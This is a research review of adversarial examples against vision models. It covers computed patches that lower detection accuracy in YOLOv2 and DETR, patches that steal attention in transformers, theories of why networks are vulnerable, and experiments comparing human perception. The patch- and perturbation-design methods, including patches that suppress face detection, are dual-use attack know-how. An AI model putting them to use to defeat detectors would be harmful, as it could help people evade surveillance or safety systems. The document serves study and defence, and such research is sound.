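Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) isolated this effect in *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection*, again using YOLOv2. They placed a square patch in the top left corner of each image, covering less than 6% of it, and attacked one class of object at a time. They used only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and they ignored false boxes on the patch itself, so neither occlusion nor invented objects at the patch could lower the score.

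| In the corner | AP |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 76.0 |
| White square | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| Picture of an out-of-place object | 75.9 |
| Computed patch | 55.4 |

The plain and random squares had no effect. The computed patch lowered average precision (AP) by 20.6 points, and in one photograph it changed the label of an untouched car to "dining table". These patches were specific to each photograph, but when Saha and colleagues computed one patch for each class and tried it on new photographs, AP again fell by 20.6 points. The effect varied widely by class. With a separate patch for each photograph, AP fell by about 35 points for trains and 5 for dining tables. On a set of street photographs, reusable patches cut AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

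Saha and colleagues lowered only the class score, which had been the least effective target in Thys and colleagues' experiment. Attacking objectness instead reduced the detector's performance by 17.5 points, slightly less than attacking the class score did. This may be because Saha's team kept every box that scored above 0.005, so an attack had to push objectness almost to zero to make a box disappear. The better score to attack seems to depend on the test.

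They attribute this to the detector's use of context, since its features for a car also reflect the road and the buildings. To test this, they rebuilt the last layers of YOLOv2 so that each box depended on a smaller part of the image. AP was then 59.6 with or without the patch, but the detector's accuracy on clean images was 17 points lower than before the change. A milder remedy penalised the detector during training for relying on features outside the box. It kept clean AP at 76.1 and AP under attack at 64.8, roughly halving the loss in AP caused by the patch.

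The restricted detector shows that the patch works through the wide area that each box depends on. It doesn't show that the network reasons about scenes, for example by mistaking a street for a dining room. A picture of an out-of-place object, which might confuse that kind of reasoning, had almost no effect. Strong features that spread from the corner and disturb those on the car would explain the results just as well.

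### One position that captures the attention

YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are old, and many newer detectors use transformers. A transformer combines information from across the image by design, so a patch can more directly affect the detection of an object far from it.

For each position in the feature grid, the network computes a query and a key, which are both lists of numbers. It multiplies the query of one position by the keys of all positions and turns the results into the attention weights described earlier, which add up to 1. Suppose there are 625 positions and every match has a score of 0. Each position then gets a weight of 1/625, or 0.16%. If the patch raises the score of its own key to 10, its weight becomes

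e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 624) ≈ 0.97

The other 624 positions, including those on real objects, share the remaining 3%.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that a single key can do this to nearly all queries at once. In trained networks, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another. So if a patch moves its key towards the queries, that key becomes the best match for most of them.

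Ordinary gradient attacks tend to fail to exploit this because the function that turns match scores into weights flattens out when one score dominates, so small changes to the pixels barely move the weights. In the inner layers of DETR, the gradient through the weights is typically around 20 times smaller than the gradient through the content they multiply. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term that directly rewards a match between the patch's key and all the queries.

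They tested four versions of DETR on 100 photographs. The patch was near the top left corner and covered less than 0.64% of the image. Like Saha and colleagues, they left out boxes that lay mostly on the patch.

| DETR version | AP, no patch | AP, ordinary patch | AP, patch also aimed at attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
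| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

On the standard ResNet-101 version, a patch designed to target only attention, not the detector's output, worked just as well, reducing AP to 2.05. This is good evidence that the patch works through attention. However, the attack computed a separate patch for each photograph and kept it in a fixed place, so it doesn't show that one printed pattern would have the same effect everywhere.

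Many later transformer detectors use deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few chosen points instead of the whole grid. Jayasundara and colleagues explain that no single key is common to all queries in this design, so one patch can't capture them all. They describe a 2025 workaround by Alam and colleagues that uses two patches. One carries the harmful pattern, and the other shifts the reading points of nearby positions towards it. Jayasundara and colleagues also defeated deformable attention with faint perturbations across the whole image.

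### Patterns that a detector reports as objects

An appearing attack searches for the pattern that gives the detector's highest confidence score for an object that isn't there. This is easier in one respect than hiding an object, because the pattern only has to push one box above the threshold, rather than every box below it.

In 2017, Brown and colleagues did something similar to classifiers, with a patch that made them output "toaster" whatever else was in the picture. A classifier gives only one label, so a strong enough patch overrides every other object in the image. A detector can report both a toaster and a dog. When Liu and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into a photograph, Faster R-CNN still found the other objects. This single example used a patch designed for classifiers, but it illustrates why inventing an object doesn't automatically hide the others.

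The detector can also put the invented object in the wrong place. As the "bike" patch was trained against Faster R-CNN, the class error fell to almost zero about halfway through, but the position error stayed fairly high to the end. The detector reported a bike, but its box did not fit the patch.

An attack meant to hide an object can accidentally make the detector report one that isn't there. One of the patches that Yang and colleagues computed against face detectors came to look like a person and caused false detections. Such a patch doesn't help someone avoid a camera, because the system still reports a face. The researchers changed the objective and obtained patches that suppressed the real faces without adding false ones.

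A detector's internal features show where invented objects come from. Vellaichamy and colleagues traced the false cars in their photograph of a kite, which they had altered with a faint perturbation rather than a patch. In the original photograph, an early feature map of Faster R-CNN responded only to the kite. In the altered one, it responded at scattered points across the empty sky. The later stages processed these responses normally, so the objectness map marked parts of the sky as likely objects.

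A pattern that a detector reports as an object may or may not look like that object to a person. Thys and colleagues could see the teddy bear in their patch, and Lee and Kolter noticed zebra stripes in theirs. But Lee and Kolter also remark, about the toaster patch, that a network can classify a pattern as a toaster even if it doesn't look like one to people.

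## Why do neural networks have this weakness?

Researchers can compute adversarial patterns reliably, but they still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to them. Any explanation has to account for some odd facts. Nearly every trained network has the weakness, including networks that make very few mistakes on ordinary images. Changes that line up with the gradient greatly increase a network's errors, while random changes of the same size have almost no effect. A pattern computed on one network also sometimes works on another.

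Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are easier to study than detectors. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks.

### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks have this weakness because they are nearly linear. Engineers build them largely from parts whose output changes roughly in proportion to their input, since these are easier to train. If the whole network also behaves this way, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output, as in the earlier arithmetic.

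This explanation predicts that one step along the gradient should often fool a deep network, and that the step's direction should matter more than its exact length. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network built from linear pieces. One step made it misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they lengthened the step for a digit while keeping the same direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the answer stayed wrong over a wide range of step lengths.

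A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong. But its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. So a less linear model can at least give its wrong answers low confidence scores. However, these networks don't generalise well to new images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that linearity doesn't explain why iterative attacks work so much better than a single step. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so recomputing it at each step gains nothing. But Nazeri and colleagues' iterative attack did far more damage to the detector DETR than a single step did. Real networks clearly aren't linear, although a single step still does some of the damage.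 A bigger gap is that linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that so many small changes can line up with.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the training images. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If a faint texture appears in most cat photographs and few others, the network can use it to recognize cats just as well as it can use ears.

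These definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any number f(x) computed from an image x. It is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that isn't robust predicts the label on clean photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

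If this is right, an adversarial perturbation contains real evidence for the wrong class, and a network should be able to learn from it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering every photograph in a training set. For example, they added a faint perturbation to a photograph of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Every label in the altered set looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

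One version assigned each wrong label at random, and the other followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned only from what people can see would call every dog a cat and score close to zero.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
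| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time, so the new networks had learned a lot about real cats and dogs from images that seemed to be mislabeled.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that resistance depends on the data as well as the training method.

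### Features and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to this work. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained weak traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a simple model that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled images, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the images labelled by the fixed rule. Ordinary features therefore explain part of the first result but apparently none of the second. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the ImageNet figure in the table. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the share is larger than Goh's comparison suggests.)

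In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can also learn from a completely mislabelled training set without perturbations. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer that the wrong labels can still pass on useful features. For example, a mediocre model might label a horse on a green field as a frog, and a second model trained on that label would learn that green suggests frogs. This seems right, but in the fixed-rule experiment the rule decided the labels in advance, so only the perturbation could have taught the new network anything correct about the classes.

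The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran computed perturbations that fooled one network while leaving ten similar networks correct. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network they worked only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment using these perturbations. The network trained in that experiment scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, which means it had learned the shifted labels, such as "cat" for dogs. The perturbations had fooled their target without containing any useful evidence about the classes.

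Nakkiran also produced the weakness in a network trained on data with no fragile features. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% had the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a sensible classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Once the network had been trained until it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its classification of almost every test image.

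Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that come from useful features from those that don't, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs".

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose, rather than hidden quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if fragile features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

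The fixed-rule experiment is still strong evidence that standard attacks exploit real patterns in the data, but Nakkiran's results show that these patterns can't be the only cause of the weakness.

### Mistakes that are never far away

In a space with many dimensions, a small region of mistakes can lie close to almost every point. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this with an artificial task in which a network must distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3.

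The spheres had 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search confined to the spheres found mistakes. The nearest mistake was an average of 0.18 away from a point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The search found no mistakes when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

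Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for any model on this task. If the model is correct on a fraction p of an n-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a fraction p of a bell curve. It is 2.33 for an accuracy of 99%, so the limit is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. The limit is this small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the mistakes are in one cap around the pole, that cap reaches nearly to the equator when it covers 1% of the sphere.

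On this account, a model can become more robust only by making fewer mistakes. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the limit on robustness by only about a third. Gilmer and colleagues trained three very different networks many times, and all of them stayed close to the limit.

"Adversarial Spheres" provides the best argument against applying its result more widely, in a test on images of handwritten digits. The paper constructs a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 to the nearest mistake. For a real network with 0.7% errors, that distance was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore be nearly as accurate on the digits with its mistakes about five times as far away. Digits vary mostly in a few directions, whereas a sphere extends equally in all of them.

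*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the theory to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but its proof requires each class to fill enough of the space, which classes of photographs may not do. The weakness can be avoided even for the spheres, since one of Gilmer and colleagues' simpler networks learned a perfect boundary when it had enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should be nearly perfect on this task, even under attack, with a modest amount of data.

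Other theorists have left out training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses geometric arguments of this kind for networks with random parameters, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also argues that the problem is general. A random network hasn't learned any features, so fragile patterns in the data can't explain its mistakes.

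### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network describes an image with a fixed number of values, or dimensions, but the network may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction. Only as many directions can be at right angles to each other as there are dimensions, so some features have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

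The overlap matters when a later layer reads off one feature:

reading = the feature's own strength + sum of (strength of each other feature × its overlap)

Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. In an ordinary photograph, few of these are active, so they barely affect the reading for "cat". An attacker who makes all 200 slightly active, at a strength of 0.1 each, adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to that reading. The linear arithmetic is the same as before, but here the way features are packed determines which directions are sensitive.

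Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 values. They controlled the packing by changing how often each feature appeared, since networks pack rare features more tightly. Vulnerability generally rose as the packing tightened, apart from one dip. In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced the packing.

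Researchers could not control superposition in ResNet18, a full-sized classifier, so they estimated it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated many more features. An iterative attack raised the average number active in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition made the ordinary ResNet18 vulnerable.

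Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more precise predictions by using the overlaps to calculate the most damaging perturbation in a small artificial task. The perturbations that gradient descent found pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones score 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

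They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as they had predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the network had to fit the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

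That last figure is also the best objection to the superposition explanation, because attacks still succeed on the network with ten dimensions even though overlap at the output explains little about them. There may be overlap in earlier layers, where it is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only possible cause.

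### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that each class simply takes up far too much of the space of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each class c, they consider every image that the network confidently assigns to it:

all images x for which p(c | x) > 0.9

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, but "confident set" is easier to remember. If the confident set for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to every image, including photographs of dogs. An attacker would then need to change a dog photograph only slightly for the network to classify it as a cat. If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional confident sets should be more robust, and other images should lie further from those sets.

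Nobody can list every image in such a set, so the researchers sampled it. They started with random noise, followed the gradient that raised the probability of "cat", and stopped as soon as it passed 0.9. They did this up to a million times and measured how the resulting images varied. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is (10λ)² / (10λ²) = 10. A second method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. When the dimension is high, the two distances are almost the same and the method needs an impractical number of samples, so it gives only a lower bound on the dimension for the networks.

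| Images and measure | Network's confident set | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, participation ratio | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, neighbour distances | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ImageNet, participation ratio | over 130,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |

The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures. The gap in the first row is even larger when both numbers use the same measure. Both networks in the table were accurate on clean photographs (95% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet), but their accuracy fell to 0% under attack.

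The researchers found the same gap in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They searched for images that matched captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a meaningless string of letters. The participation ratio was over 135,000 for every caption, and they could not tell the real captions from the nonsense one by dimension. All the images looked like noise. The control shows that the high dimension does not come from the variety of real bedrooms. However, the search required a match score of 0.6, and ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 with simple captions, so CLIP's confident set for "cat" would leave out ordinary photographs of cats.

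To examine how a confident set's dimension affects its distance from a random image, Salvatore and colleagues simulated the set as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The squared distance was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is 512.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies under attack ranging from 0% to over 70%, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional confident sets, and random images lay further from those sets. In the most robust networks the participation ratio was about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. A few samples from one of these networks looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, and came from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

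### What the 3,060 dimensions measure

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because it counts every image the network accepts as a cat but, for people, only photographs that someone has taken. People can recognise a cat in a grainy picture, and grain can change an image in all 3,072 directions. So, strictly speaking, the set of images that people accept as cats has 3,072 dimensions too.

However, the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose cat photographs have a variance of 20 in each of ten directions, and someone adds noise with a variance of 0.01 in all 3,072 directions. The ratio rises only from 10 to about 13, so noisy photographs alone don't close the gap.

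The sampling method is a bigger problem, because every search starts from noise. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet, almost the same as the reported figures. A search that started from photographs of dogs and trucks would probably find "cats" that vary about as little as photographs do. So the 3,060 seems to reflect the starting points as much as the network. Starting from noise also makes the link between dimension and distance less surprising, since a short search necessarily leaves the noise almost unchanged.

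The distances don't fully explain the attacks either. A standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change each value by up to 8/255, which allows a squared distance of at most about 3, much less than the simulated distance of 50. For real networks, the measured squared distance falls towards zero when the dimension is high, which is consistent with small attacks succeeding. But it reaches about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets, which belong to robust networks, and attacks within the limit of 3 still fool even the best of those networks on many images. An attack can succeed without reaching the region where the network is 90% confident, because it only has to make some wrong class score highest.

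The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on real photographs, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident. Requiring 90% from a robust network therefore selects unusually extreme images, and this alone could shrink the set and move it further away.

Even a perfect correlation across 18 networks wouldn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Most of the robust networks were adversarially trained, and that training could produce both. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained these networks to reduce the dimension, which makes the correlation more interesting but also means that nobody has directly tested whether reducing it makes a network more robust. One network had an accuracy of 43% under attack although its participation ratios were still between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can apparently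 gain a lot of robustness before most of the reduction in dimension happens.

Standard and robust networks still differ. For a standard network, almost any noise image is very close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat", while for robust networks the distance is much greater. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014, when one of their CIFAR-10 networks gave more than 50% confidence to some class on 93.4% of noise images. The new measurements extend this to modern networks and larger images, but they may describe the weakness rather than explain it.

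### From classifiers to detectors

The linear account applies most easily to detectors, because their scores come from the same kind of arithmetic. Xie and colleagues showed, by shuffling perturbations, that alignment matters in detectors too. But a visible patch changes its pixels far more than a faint perturbation does, so the linear approximation is less reliable for patches.

The definition of fragile features has to be broadened to cover patches. Ilyas and colleagues define these features by their sensitivity to small changes, but a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. In detectors, the nearest equivalent may be context, the scene around an object. When Saha and colleagues kept a detector from using the wider scene, it resisted the patch in the corner of the image but became less accurate on clean images. This suggests that the surroundings were a useful clue that an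 attacker could corrupt.

Superposition at the output is probably less of a problem for common detectors. COCO has 80 object classes, and detectors usually represent each candidate box with several hundred values, so each class can have its own direction. Any harmful superposition would have to be among the features in earlier layers.

Salvatore and colleagues' result is the hardest to apply to detectors, since they tested only classifiers and CLIP. The classifiers have to divide their confidence among the ten classes even when the image is noise. A detector can report nothing, and its training includes large areas of background where that is the right answer. An attack can still make it detect cars in an empty sky, but we can't infer from this how close such images are to a typical photograph.

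The geometric account predicts that better detectors will be slightly more robust. When Xie and colleagues used more training images, accuracy rose on clean photographs but fell under attack. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the predicted gain is so small.

### Why a pattern works on a second network

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task learn roughly the same function and so have similar weights. A perturbation that lines up with one network's weights therefore partly lines up with another's. They tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial digits computed on a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They also combined twelve networks that differed only in their random settings during training. Perturbations computed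 on one network gave the combined model an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations computed on all twelve.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile features from the data. They trained five types of network on the mislabelled images. The types that learned most from those images were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, as they did not transfer to other networks, and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

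Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transfer more often between networks that arrange their features similarly. In an artificial task, they varied how often features appeared together in the training data. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features came in pairs, 33% did. When all the features were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

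Geometry and the oversized sets of inputs that networks classify confidently don't explain transfer nearly as well. They give reasons why every network misclassifies some input close to every image, but not why two networks should make the same mistake on the same input.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that similar training data isn't enough for a perturbation to transfer between detectors. Their perturbation transferred well between two detectors with the same backbone and different training sets, but barely affected a detector with a different backbone and the same training set. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, saying that some fragile features may be learnable only by certain types of network. But the result is hard to explain if the weakness comes entirely from the data.

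### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, while fragile features and superposition may explain why some directions are more sensitive than others. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the mislabelling experiment in terms of superposition and suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features.

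Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. If researchers could reduce the overlap throughout a full-sized network without changing its training images, most of the weakness would remain under the first view, and much of it would disappear under the second.

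One way to test Salvatore and colleagues' theory would be to directly shrink the sets of inputs that a network classifies confidently, without adversarial training, and see whether robustness improves. The samples should start from photographs as well as noise, and the confidence threshold should be adjusted to each network's usual confidence.

The fixed-rule experiment could also work for detectors. Researchers could perturb photographs so that a detector misnames boats as bicycles and bicycles as cars, keep the false labels, and train a new detector on these photographs. If the new detector then named real bicycles correctly in clean photographs, the perturbations must have contained real evidence of bicycles. If it called them cars, it would have learned only from what people can see, and the perturbations would look more like Nakkiran's bugs.

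## How does human vision differ, and can people be fooled too?

Someone who passes a man in a loudly patterned shirt sees the pattern as part of the shirt. If part of the pattern resembles a teddy bear, they see a man with a teddy bear on his shirt. The pattern doesn't affect whether they think a person is there. A detector outputs only boxes with class names, so it can't report that a pattern is printed on a shirt. It processes the shirt's pixels in the same calculation as the pixels of the head and legs.

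Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference. People rely more on an object's shape than its texture, and also on how its parts fit together. The brain sends signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones, and people can look again. They also know how surfaces behave, for example that cloth can have a picture printed on it. The evidence is strongest for shape and weakest for knowledge of surfaces. Almost all the evidence comes from comparing people with image classifiers rather than detectors, and none of the experiments used a person in a patterned shirt.

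Faint perturbations may fail to fool people partly because the eye can't detect them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel displayed on a monitor. A network receives the exact numbers, while a person sees the image on a screen, through eyes with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. These limits can't explain why people aren't fooled by patches they can see clearly.

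### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Viewers saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then picked one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. In this and eight related experiments, 97 people gave 48,560 answers.

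| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Both people and networks gave many such answers, because the repainting made some objects hard to recognise. Even so, the gap is too large for a few bad images to explain.

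People also did much better than the networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. This is weaker evidence, because the networks had trained only on photographs and tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of the network's choices based on shape rose from 22% to 81%. The retrained network also handled most kinds of noise and distortion better, though it handled blur worse. None of those distortions was computed to fool the network, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle adversarial patterns.

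Geirhos and colleagues also used their networks as backbones for the detector Faster R-CNN. Its AP on ordinary photographs rose from 70.7 to 75.1 with a backbone trained on both original and repainted images and then on the originals alone. AP was 70.6 with the backbone trained only on repainted images. That backbone had the 81% preference for shape, so the preference can't be the whole reason for the gain. It was also much less accurate at classifying ordinary photographs (60% compared with 76%), which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of preferring shape.

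### Recognition from small pieces

A network can classify images surprisingly well without information about how the parts of an object fit together. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image, so they can't use relationships between distant parts. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five labels (out of 1,000) included the right one for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50.

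After training on the repainted photographs, the same BagNet reached only 10.0% on them, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. So training on ordinary photographs does little to make a network learn how parts are arranged. A network that has not learned this may be unable to use the head above a shirt and the legs below it to detect a person when the shirt has a strong texture. This would fit how patches work, but it is conjecture, because Geirhos and colleagues did not attack these networks with patches.

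### A sixteenth of a second

An ordinary classifier processes an image once, from pixels to label. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, and people also move their eyes around a scene. If feedback and eye movements protect people, they should be easier to fool when they have almost no time to look.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested 38 people. For each picture, participants chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white noise to limit further processing.

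The researchers added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then computed the perturbations on all ten at once. Pixel values could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the common limit of 8. The changes were visible, but someone with time to look would still usually name the animal or vegetable correctly. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the image. The upright perturbations fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

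People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher. These appear to be the same 38 people, since the numbers in each task match.

People might have made more mistakes with the upright perturbation only because it hid more of the useful detail. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answer choices were wrong. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. In all three tasks, people chose the targeted class more often than chance, which is good evidence that the perturbation carried some information about that class that people could pick up.

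The evidence on feedback is much weaker. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback may make people more robust. They also suggest that people with time to look may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations, which nobody can compute because the brain's parameters are unknown. Their experiment didn't compare these explanations.

In a later test by Veerabadran and colleagues, fifty people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit. They got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbation and 8.9% wrong with the control. The 4.6-point difference is within the range for brief viewing, so extra time did not clearly remove the effect. These were different people from those in the brief-viewing tests, and the researchers think the perturbations may have hidden important parts of the animals. Even so, it is still too early to credit feedback with most of the difference between people and networks.

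### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Most attacks on networks use much smaller changes than 32 brightness steps. To test whether such small changes affect people at all, Veerabadran and colleagues showed viewers two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, the researchers asked which picture looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

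If people had simply picked the sharper or less damaged picture, they would have picked the same one whichever question they heard. Instead, their choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. Two other experiments used different pairs, such as a cat perturbed to look more cat-like beside the same cat perturbed to look less so. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants, who chose the predicted picture 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

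In the omelette experiment, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time when the images were changed by only two brightness steps, the same amount as in the earlier linear example. A network that wasn't used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the effect on the network was about 18 times as large. Inattentive participants may have pulled the human result towards 50%, but that probably explains little of the gap.

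When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single perturbed pictures and asked what they showed, people made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. The experiments therefore found that people and networks share a sensitivity to the perturbations, but in people it is far too weak to change what they see.

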